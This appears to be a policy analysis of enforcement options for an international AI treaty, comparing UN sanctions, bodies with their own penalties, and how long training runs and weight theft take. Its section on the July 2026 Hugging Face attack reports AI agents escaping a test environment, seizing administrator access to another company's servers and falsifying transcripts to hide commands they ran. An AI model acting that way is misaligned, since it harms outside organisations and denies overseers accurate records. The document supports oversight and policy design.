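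The eight-member expert panel on North Korea had investigated sanctions violations since 2009 and published detailed reports on smuggling, banned coal shipments and theft by hackers. By early 2024 it was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid. On 28 March, Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal, arguing that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. Thirteen Council members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The panel stopped work on 30 April.

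The sanctions on North Korea remain in force because they have no expiry date and the United States could veto any resolution to remove them. The panel that tracked compliance needed a new vote every year, so Russia was able to block its renewal, and the UN no longer monitors the sanctions closely.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said North Korea had shipped Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition the previous year. The United States wants a similar arrangement for Iran. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that "blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny", according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). He accused Russia of sending fighter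 aircraft to Iran in late 2025. He did not say how the arrangement would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

A group of governments can collect and publish evidence without a Council vote, but it has less authority than a UN panel because all its members are on one side of the dispute. Countries that trade with North Korea or Iran have no duty to answer its questions, and Russia can dismiss its reports as the work of its enemies.

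### What UN sanctions achieved

Even when the Council imposes sanctions, they may not change what a state does. The best data come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers and practitioners led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, which studied UN sanctions on 23 countries or conflicts between 1991 and 2013. Because the Council often changes its aims and measures during a case, the group divided the cases into 63 episodes and judged each separately.

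The researchers looked at three aims. Coercing means getting the target to change its behaviour. Constraining means making the forbidden activity harder, for example by cutting off money or equipment. Signalling means telling the target and other countries that the behaviour is a violation.

UN sanctions counted as effective only if the outcome scored at least 4 on a five-point scale and the sanctions' contribution to that outcome scored at least 3 on a similar scale. If a government gave in completely because it had lost a war, the episode would meet the first condition but not the second. By this test, sanctions coerced the target in about 10% of episodes, constrained it in about 27%, and sent an effective signal in about the same share.

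Most of the episodes behind these figures concerned civil wars, and only a few concerned weapons programmes. The UN almost never used sanctions alone, so the researchers had to judge how much of an outcome came from them rather than from mediation, other countries' sanctions or force. The data also leave out the most successful cases, in which a state obeyed the rules because it feared sanctions.

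Sanctions can severely constrain a country without coercing it into compliance, as North Korea shows. In 2017 the Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and restricted its oil imports. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% the following year. This was an enormous loss for a poor country, but the government kept its nuclear weapons and continued to build missiles.

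The UN sanctions on Iran worked mostly in combination with other sanctions. The Council restricted nuclear and missile supplies, arms and some banks, but it never banned Iranian oil. American financial sanctions and the EU's 2012 oil embargo roughly halved Iran's oil exports. It is hard to say how much the UN sanctions contributed to the 2015 deal. A fair guess is that they would not have been enough on their own to make Iran negotiate seriously, but that fewer participants would have joined the other sanctions without them.

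The accused state resisted in five referrals: Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993 and 2003, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. The Council issued a binding order within a year in two of them. If that 40% rate held and sanctions then coerced the target 10% of the time, a referral would change a state's behaviour in about 4% of cases. This estimate is rough, because five cases are far too few for a reliable rate and the 10% comes mostly from other kinds of dispute.

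Deterrence may be stronger than the 4% suggests, because a state can lose a great deal without giving in. The inequality drawn from Iklé depends on the expected loss. With a 90% chance of detection and a 40% chance of a binding response, a breach stops being worthwhile once the loss is about 2.8 times the gain. Sanctions as heavy as those on North Korea could well reach that level for a small economy. But the 40% is an average, and a government that knows how Russia or China will vote can estimate its own chances much more accurately.

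### When the permanent members agreed

Defenders of referral can point out that when its permanent members agreed, the Council took measures on a scale that no verification agency could have ordered. Russia and China voted for all six resolutions against Iran between 2006 and 2010. The Council unanimously imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea ten times between 2006 and 2017. Its plan for Syria removed a large chemical arsenal without a war between Syria and the United States.

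They can also argue that a referral is useful even when the Council does nothing. The EU drew on the Council's 2010 resolution when it introduced its own restrictions on Iran's banks and energy industry, and governments that hesitate to act alone may act more readily on a finding by an international board. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, did not expect the September referral to lead to new UN penalties. It still valued the vote as a political message that Iran must meet its safeguards commitments despite the attacks on its facilities.

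A Security Council resolution cannot pass unless the permanent members at least tolerate it, so saying that the Council acts when they agree explains less than it seems to. A treaty designer needs to know how often they will agree, and for how long. In the successful cases, the accused state was either isolated, like Iraq, or had protectors who were themselves worried about its weapons, like North Korea. China did not want a nuclear test near its border, and Russia did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons.

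These interests changed. Russia began fighting on the Syrian government's side in September 2015, a month after voting for the joint investigation. It voted to create the North Korea panel in 2009 and ended it after it began buying North Korean arms. It supported sanctions on Iran for years before buying Iranian drones for the war in Ukraine. A referral procedure can look reliable when governments negotiate it and fail ten years later, even if the treaty hasn't changed.

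The claim about measures outside the Council has more support, but whether it is true depends heavily on who takes them. The United States and the EU could hurt Iran because so much trade and banking passes through their markets. Both were ready to act before 2010, so the referral probably widened a coalition that already existed. Syria's referral in 2011 added little, since Western governments were already imposing sanctions over the killing of protesters. No case shows countries forming a new coalition because of an international board's finding against a country that could retaliate on the same scale.

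## What international bodies with their own penalties have done with them

Several international bodies can already impose penalties without asking the Security Council, mostly on companies and sometimes on states.

### Nuclear companies in the European Union

Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Commission inspects civil nuclear companies in the EU and can punish them directly. Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity: a warning, the loss of special benefits such as technical assistance, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. Withdrawal is easier to justify than an ordinary confiscation because the treaty makes the Community the owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use and gives companies only the right to use it.

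In 1990, the Commission used the third sanction against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. The company had exported enriched uranium to the United States by mistake and without notifying the Commission. On 1 August, the Commission decided to place it under administration for four months. The European Court of Justice dismissed the company's challenge on 21 January 1993, nearly two and a half years later.

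The treaty requires the Commission to agree with the host state on who the administrator will be, so an uncooperative German government could have held up the penalty. An appeal also suspends any of the four sanctions unless the court orders immediate enforcement. This is fair to a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it could let an AI developer appeal and finish its training run before the court ruled. An AI treaty would need to exempt temporary stop orders from such a rule.

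The Commission has used warnings in other cases. In February 2006 it announced one against British Nuclear Group Sellafield (European Commission, 2006). It later warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre for declaring its technical characteristics late and having no reliable system to account for its nuclear material. A warning by itself does a company little harm, but the Commission can also take away the nuclear material a plant needs to run. Severe sanctions may be rare because this threat works, or because the Commission avoids confrontations with companies that governments want to protect.

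### Contractors the World Bank will not hire

The World Bank lends to governments, and it excludes companies that commit fraud or corruption on the projects it finances. Its investigators bring the evidence to a suspension and debarment officer, who makes the first decision. A company that disagrees can take the case to a Sanctions Board. The Bank only has to show that misconduct is more likely than not, a much lower standard than criminal courts apply.

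Under a 2010 agreement, four other development banks also exclude companies that the World Bank debars for more than a year. The Bank sanctions dozens of companies and individuals in a typical year. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) reports that complaints rose and sanctions held steady in the year to June 2025, with a greater emphasis on rehabilitation. Many companies never reach the Sanctions Board. The World Bank Group's *FY25 Sanctions System Data Companion* counts settlements and uncontested determinations alongside the Board's decisions.

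In April 2013, the World Bank debarred the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin and more than 100 affiliates for ten years under a settlement. The Bank had accused the company of misconduct over a planned bridge across the Padma river in Bangladesh. The settlement required the company to improve its compliance programme, and the Bank released it two years early, in 2021.

National courts had almost no influence on this penalty. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Bank's legal immunity protected its investigators' files from disclosure in a criminal case over the bridge. The next year, an Ontario judge acquitted the three remaining defendants after another ruling excluded the wiretap evidence. The debarment stayed in force because SNC-Lavalin had agreed to it and the Bank did not have to prove its case to a criminal standard. Debarment is therefore quick to enforce, since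 the Bank only has to stop giving a company work, but a company it has wrongly accused has nobody outside the Bank to appeal to.

The Bank had less success with the government of Bangladesh. In June 2012, the Bank cancelled its $1.2 billion credit for the bridge. Bangladesh then paid for the bridge out of its own budget and opened it ten years later.

### A seabed company with a second regulator

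The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. If a contractor ignores warnings and commits serious, persistent and wilful violations, the Authority can suspend or terminate its contract. It can also impose fines in proportion to the violation.

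The Authority normally cannot carry out any of these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to use its judicial remedies. Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. However, the Authority can issue an emergency order suspending operations at once to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An AI treaty could do the same by letting a developer appeal before paying a fine, while requiring it to obey a stop order immediately.

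The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian mining firm, has two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), that each hold a contract to explore about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and TMC applied for one through an American subsidiary.

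The Authority's governing Council responded that July by asking its technical commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. According to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), the Council discussed the inquiry again in March 2026 but still had not finished the rules for commercial mining. By then the American process offered TMC a way to start mining, which the Authority could not yet offer.

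NORI's contract was up for renewal in July 2026. According to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, NORI sued in June to stop the Authority from cancelling the contract, and TOML brought a parallel case. The two companies complained that the Authority had singled them out for possible non-compliance without warning them or disclosing its reasons. They asked the judges to forbid any decision against their contract extensions until the Authority had corrected these faults.

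On 18 July, about six weeks after NORI's lawsuit became public, the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give both companies enough information to respond to the inquiry. The orders did not end the inquiry or settle whether the companies had broken their contracts, but TMC (2026) presented them as a victory. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) points out that the Council had itself told the investigators to respect due process and give the companies an effective opportunity to respond.

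According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), contractors can now challenge the Authority's conduct during an investigation, without waiting for a final decision. Early review might have spared Yassin Kadi years of litigation over his frozen assets, but it also gives a wealthy company a way to slow an investigation before anyone has found a breach. The six weeks the Chamber took would be tolerable in a dispute over a fifteen-year exploration contract, but would be a large part of a four-month training run.

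The Council, which was meeting when the judges issued their orders, extended the disputed contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. TMC therefore kept an international contract while pursuing American approval. In September, the US ocean agency certified the company's application for an exploration licence, a step towards granting it. Conservation groups sued on the 30th because the agency had not released the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

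American approval may be less useful to mining companies than it appears. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes growing legal risks for companies that mine under the order. Members of the convention have promised not to recognise mineral claims made outside its rules, so a company might struggle to sell its metals in their markets. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage before mining begins. That would make the American government responsible for harm, but it would not give the Authority power over an American licence.

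### The European Commission and frontier AI

The European Commission can also penalise frontier AI companies. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which covers one regional market, rather than an international agreement on AI. Still, no other body above the national level has comparable powers over these companies. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties did, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

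The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

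Losing the European market could hurt a large company more than the fine. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of 20 billion euros, 4 billion of it from the EU, and stands to gain 1 billion by releasing a model before completing the required safety work. The maximum fine is 600 million euros, so the early release is profitable even if the fine is certain. Exclusion from the EU would cost the developer 1 billion in revenue every three months.

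*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before it has proved a breach, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points, at first sight, to an infringement. The article on interim measures sets no end date for them. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and show it the documents those findings mention, except for confidential parts.

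The same regulation lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners were testing. Before August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI's offer of access and the pressure on Anthropic to do the same with its Mythos model.

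#### What it has done so far

The Commission's AI Office began by sending companies requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

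In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

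By early December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not announced a fine, an interim measure or the withdrawal of a model.

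Part of the delay may come from uncertainty about what the law covers. Some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, which would leave out the test environments where the incidents began. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this interpretation, the Commission could punish a company for the consequences of an escape but could not stop a risky training run that stayed inside the laboratory. A treaty that limits training would need to explicitly give its agency the power to stop such runs.

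The AI Office also has a small staff for the work. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market, and to add capacity to check what companies declare, including how much computing power they use.

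The Commission can penalise an American company without another body's vote, but it still has to consider how the US government would respond. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. There is no public evidence that this concern has delayed the case, but an AI agency that could impose its own penalties could face the same pressure, particularly if it depended on the accused company's home government for money.

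The OPCW has far more members than the EU but much less power over AI companies. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot require a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review, even if they concern chemical weapons.

### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, relies on trade penalties against states. If a country lacks adequate wildlife laws or tolerates fraudulent permits, the convention's Standing Committee, a group of member governments, can recommend that all other members stop some or all of their wildlife trade with it. The recommendation is not strictly binding, and each country's customs officers carry it out. In recent years, roughly thirty countries at a time have been under such recommendations. Some recommendations cover all commercial trade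 in listed species, and others cover only particular plants or animals.

These suspensions can bring a quick response. On 27 March 2023, CITES suspended commercial trade in listed species with Mexico because its plan against illegal fishing for totoaba was inadequate. The nets used to catch this fish also drown the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexican waters. Mexico, which exports crocodile leather and other wildlife products, submitted a better plan, and CITES lifted the suspension on 13 April, after 17 days. A survey that spring found only about ten vaquitas, and later surveys have found no clear recovery. The suspension led to a new plan, but it is much harder to show that it reduced illegal fishing.

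Italy, a wealthy country whose leather industry used imported reptile skins, also responded. The Standing Committee recommended a suspension against it in 1992, and lifted the measure the following year after Italy strengthened its laws. CITES suspended Guinea's commercial wildlife trade in 2013 over fraudulent export permits, including permits for chimpanzees, and the suspension was still in force ten years later. Guinea had more to gain from legal trade than from isolation, but a government that cannot control its permit office may be unable to satisfy the Committee even if it wants to.

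The general effect of these suspensions is difficult to measure. Countries with weak governments are more likely both to receive one and to have continuing problems with smuggling, so a simple comparison with other countries would make suspensions look less effective than they are. Counting only the countries that passed new laws would make suspensions look more effective than they are, since a law may change little in practice.

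The threat of a penalty is sometimes enough to make a country comply. In October 2018, the CITES Standing Committee found that Japan had broken the convention by bringing home meat from sei whales it had caught on the high seas. Japan agreed to stop before the Committee recommended any trade suspension. From July 2019, it hunted the whales in its own waters, where the CITES rule on catches from the high seas does not apply. A country can therefore obey an international body and still continue much of what the rule was meant to prevent. An AI developer might similarly move its research to a method that a limit on training runs does not cover.

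### Syria's vote and North Korea's aid

Arms control agencies have weaker penalties than CITES. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not. On 21 April 2021, 286 days after the Council's decision, the Conference of the States Parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council, and hold office in the organisation.

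The suspension did not make President Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Russia could still defend Syria in the OPCW, and Assad could govern without a vote there. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus two months later. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after the director-general reported that the country had completed the required steps. This gave the new government a clear way to regain them, but the change of government made progress possible.

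The IAEA had an even worse result with North Korea. In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had produced. On 10 June, the IAEA Board suspended all technical aid to the country except medical projects. North Korea withdrew from the agency three days later.

North Korea's inspection agreement came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and remained in force after the country left the agency, but North Korea claimed that it no longer had to admit inspectors. Former US president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang that week and persuaded Kim Il Sung to let the inspectors stay while North Korea and the United States negotiated. Cutting off the aid had given North Korea an excuse to leave and almost no reason to comply, because the aid was worth very little compared with a plutonium programme. Syria and North Korea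 had no court in which to challenge these measures, though neither had shown much interest in a legal solution.

### Whether the target can go elsewhere

These cases seem to suggest that direct penalties work best on states that need what the body controls and, with some exceptions, on companies that courts can reach. A court can help a body take away something such as money or uranium, but the World Bank did not need one because it only had to stop awarding contracts. In the seabed dispute, the company used the court against the regulator.

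How much a company or state loses when a contract or benefit is withdrawn depends on how easily it can replace it. If the contract or benefit is worth *V* and the best substitute is worth *S*, losing it costs *V − S*. Suppose an exploration contract is worth 100 million dollars and a company would gain 30 million by breaking its terms. If a licence from another government is worth 80 million, losing the contract costs only 20 million, and the company is better off breaking the rules. If enough countries refuse minerals mined under that licence, its value might fall to 40 million. Losing the contract would then cost 60 million, and the company would be better off complying.

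| Target | What the body could withhold | Possible substitute | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Nuclear Fuels | Nuclear material and control of the plant | Almost none in the EU | The court upheld the penalty |
| SNC-Lavalin | Work financed by development banks | Other clients | Accepted debarment and reformed its compliance |
| The Metals Company | Exploration contracts | An American licence | Sued, and kept a disputed contract |
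| Bangladesh | A loan for a bridge | Its own budget | Built the bridge without the loan |
| Mexico | Legal wildlife trade with other members | Very little legal trade | Submitted a better plan within 17 days |
| Guinea | The same | Very little legal trade | Still suspended after ten years |
| Syria | Votes and offices | None needed | No compliance until the government fell |
| North Korea | Technical aid | Its own programme | Left the agency |

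Guinea is the clearest exception, because it had no good substitute and still did not meet the Committee's demands. SNC-Lavalin is a partial exception. It had many other clients and could have survived without development banks, but a settlement gave it a fixed penalty and a chance of early release. Companies also care about their reputation with customers who read the Bank's list, much as countries on the Financial Action Task Force's lists worry about investors.

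Hungary's case shows that a body can collect a penalty without changing a state's behaviour. In June 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million for each day it kept ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The daily penalty continued for more than a year because the government valued its asylum policy more than the money. An AI agency could make collection easier by holding a deposit from each member, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model would probably accept losing the deposit.

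An AI agency would have more influence if it controlled something that developers constantly need and cannot easily replace, perhaps access to a large market or a supply of advanced chips. The seabed dispute suggests that even this influence would be fragile, because one large country outside the agreement could offer a penalised company the data centres, chips and customers it had lost.

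## How much time an AI breach leaves for a decision

Building a secret data centre takes months or years, but a thief can copy a finished model in minutes. An enforcement procedure that is quick enough to stop the construction may therefore be too slow to prevent the theft.

### Four kinds of breach

Building an undeclared data centre leaves the most time. The operator needs land, chips, cooling and a power supply, and a large site usually takes more than a year. Using an existing building can be much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed about 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Even at that speed, if somebody noticed the work in the first month, an agency's board could meet several times before the site opened.

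A forbidden training run takes days to months. Halting it partway leaves the model unfinished, but developers regularly save the state of a run so they can restart it after a fault. Inspectors therefore have to secure the saved copies too, or the developer could resume the run elsewhere.

The release or theft of model weights leaves almost no time for a decision. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. After that, a stop order is too late. Only precautions taken before the theft can provide more time. If a site used only for training limited its outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take nearly 12 days. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights against theft among the measures that developers need to start on early.

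AI agents that act outside their permitted scope can do serious harm within hours or days, even if nobody decided to break a rule. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of infected computers, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. That is one executive's forecast, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company on a smaller scale in July 2026.

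### How long a training run takes

A training run that needs *C* operations takes *C / (N × R)* seconds on *N* chips that each deliver *R* useful operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. Developers get only part of that, and 40%, or 4 × 10¹⁴, is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 of these chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

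Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100s. The formula gives 67 days for that run, but the 30.8 million chip-hours Meta reported come to about 78 days on that many chips, so a real run can take somewhat longer than the formula predicts. Newer chips shorten the time. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the H100's peak speed, and at 40% of that peak it performs nearly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

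| Chips | 10²⁴ operations, H100-class chips | 10²⁴ operations, newer chips | 10²⁶ operations, H100-class chips | 10²⁶ operations, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours | 289 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 29 days | 12 days |

In the latest Iran case, 454 days passed between the IAEA Board's finding and its referral to the UN Security Council, according to dates in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In that time, 100,000 H100-class chips could complete fifteen runs of 10²⁶ operations one after another, and 10,000 chips could complete 156 runs of 10²⁴ operations.

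That comparison makes referral look slower than it has to be, because the Board chose to wait and has reported other countries on the day of the finding. The Security Council can also act quickly. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day the invasion began, and imposed sanctions four days later. Even at that speed, sanctions would come after the three-day run had finished.

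A low limit on training therefore has a drawback, since a company needs less time to complete a training run that breaks it. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ operations because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train, which 10,000 H100-class chips could perform in under 12 days.

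The draft makes up for this by forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take almost five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. To finish sooner, a violator would have to connect many such groups or use a monitored site, where inspectors would already be present.

### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

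The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running the models broke out of the test environment. Nobody at the company ordered the attack, and no treaty covered it.

The agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's production servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, the company had contacted the police but did not know which model the agents ran on.

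OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its internal systems led OpenAI to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. It discovered its role in the attack almost by accident on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

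The table compares the Security Council's options at the time with those of a hypothetical agency that had inspectors at OpenAI and could issue stop orders.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the agency could have done | What the Security Council could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert revealed agents probing OpenAI's internal network, but staff let the test continue | Pause the test | Nothing, since nobody outside knew |
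| 5–7 July | OpenAI shut down a system that agents had taken over, then resumed testing | Require a review before testing resumed | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Disconnect them, if somebody noticed over the weekend | Nothing, since nobody had identified the attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Tell every AI company to check its logs | Call on states to help find the source |
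| 20–21 July | OpenAI found the link and made it public | Secure the models and the evidence | Question the United States, which could veto any measure |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports | Begin deciding on responsibility and penalties | Debate the evidence |

An agency would have had its best chance to intervene before the attack, when only OpenAI had the evidence. The company could have stopped the test on 27 June without a vote, a hearing or anyone's permission, but it took 22 days to stop the tests for good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Hacking alarms are easy to dismiss during a hacking test. An inspector might have dismissed them too, so a power to order a stop would have helped only if the inspector had understood the alarms.

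A duty to warn others might have been more useful than a power to punish. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify its neighbours, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to report on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its systems, six days before they attacked Hugging Face. Collecting such reports centrally would also make patterns easier to see. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

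Securing the models also took much longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI had shut down the work involving the model family by 23 July and secured the weights, but it found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had full control of its own computers and still needed nine days after making the link to find every version in use, so foreign inspectors would probably need longer.

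The outside investigation took longer still. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI invited the researchers and could remove non-public information from their report. An agency with a legal right of entry could have started earlier, but it would have had the same amount of material to review.

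Some of the evidence was also unreliable. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. An agency that reached a finding quickly from the logs might have trusted records that the agents had altered. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's statement. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that the problem is "not only a question of speed", because future agents may understand safeguards and plan around them.

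### One forbidden run under four designs

Suppose a company starts the 29-day run of 10²⁶ operations without the approval a treaty requires. An alarm goes off at its data centre on day 5, and a second team of inspectors confirms the breach on day 15.

The table uses these dates for every design. It assumes that the agency's board makes its finding on day 15 and that the Security Council then takes 28 days to act, as it did against Iraq in 1991. It also assumes that the company's home government acts within a day of the alarm and that the company obeys. The US government's June order against Anthropic suggests that a government can act that quickly.

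| Design | When the halt takes effect | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| The agency issues a stop order | Day 5 | Confirmation by the board, up to 30 days, with the chips already off |
| The board refers the case to the Security Council | Day 43, after the run has ended | The Council's choice of remedy |
| The home government orders a halt | Day 6 | The government's decision to act, which has no deadline |
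| A penalty takes effect 30 days after the finding, as under snapback | Day 45, after the run has ended | The waiting period |
| Chip licences lapse every seven days | Day 7 | The wait for the current licence to expire |

Automatic penalties can still be too slow, as the two automatic triggers in the last two rows show. Snapback's 30-day wait is longer than the training run, and a 30-day chip licence issued at the start would expire a day after the run ended. Weekly licences would expire during the run, but in the earlier example of 400 data centres they would raise wrongful stoppages from about 24 to 104 a year.

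A temporary stop order could make referral workable. If the agency halted the run on day 5 and the order lapsed on day 35, the company could train for another eight days before the Council acted on day 43. The company would then have completed only 13 of the 29 days of training, so the model would still be unfinished when the Council decided.

None of this helps much if the home government supports the run. The agency's order is ignored, the government doesn't issue its own, and only a working lock on the chips stops the training. The three-day run is even harder to stop because it ends two days before the alarm. For such short runs, the agency has to control the chips in advance, for example by requiring its approval before a run can start.

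### Whether a slower decision could be enough

Defenders of slower procedures can argue that if a violator has to build a new data centre before it can train anything, detecting the construction early gives governments months to respond. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to detect, so they prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them. They also warn that a violator could spread a training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the large data centre in the example.

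A government could also expel the inspectors from a lawful data centre and begin training there. The warning time would then be no longer than the training run, which could be far shorter than the year that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants counted on for nuclear plants. To make a run of 10²⁶ operations last the 454 days of the Iran case, a treaty would have to limit the country to about 6,400 H100-class chips that could work together.

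Another argument is that penalties work mainly by deterring breaches. Delay alone weakens deterrence only slightly. If a government discounts future losses by 10% a year, a certain penalty that arrives after 454 days still counts for about 89% as much as an immediate one. A slow but certain penalty could therefore deter better than a fast one that rarely happens. But a government might expect the forbidden model to make it strong enough to escape the penalty, and the delay would then give it the time it needs.

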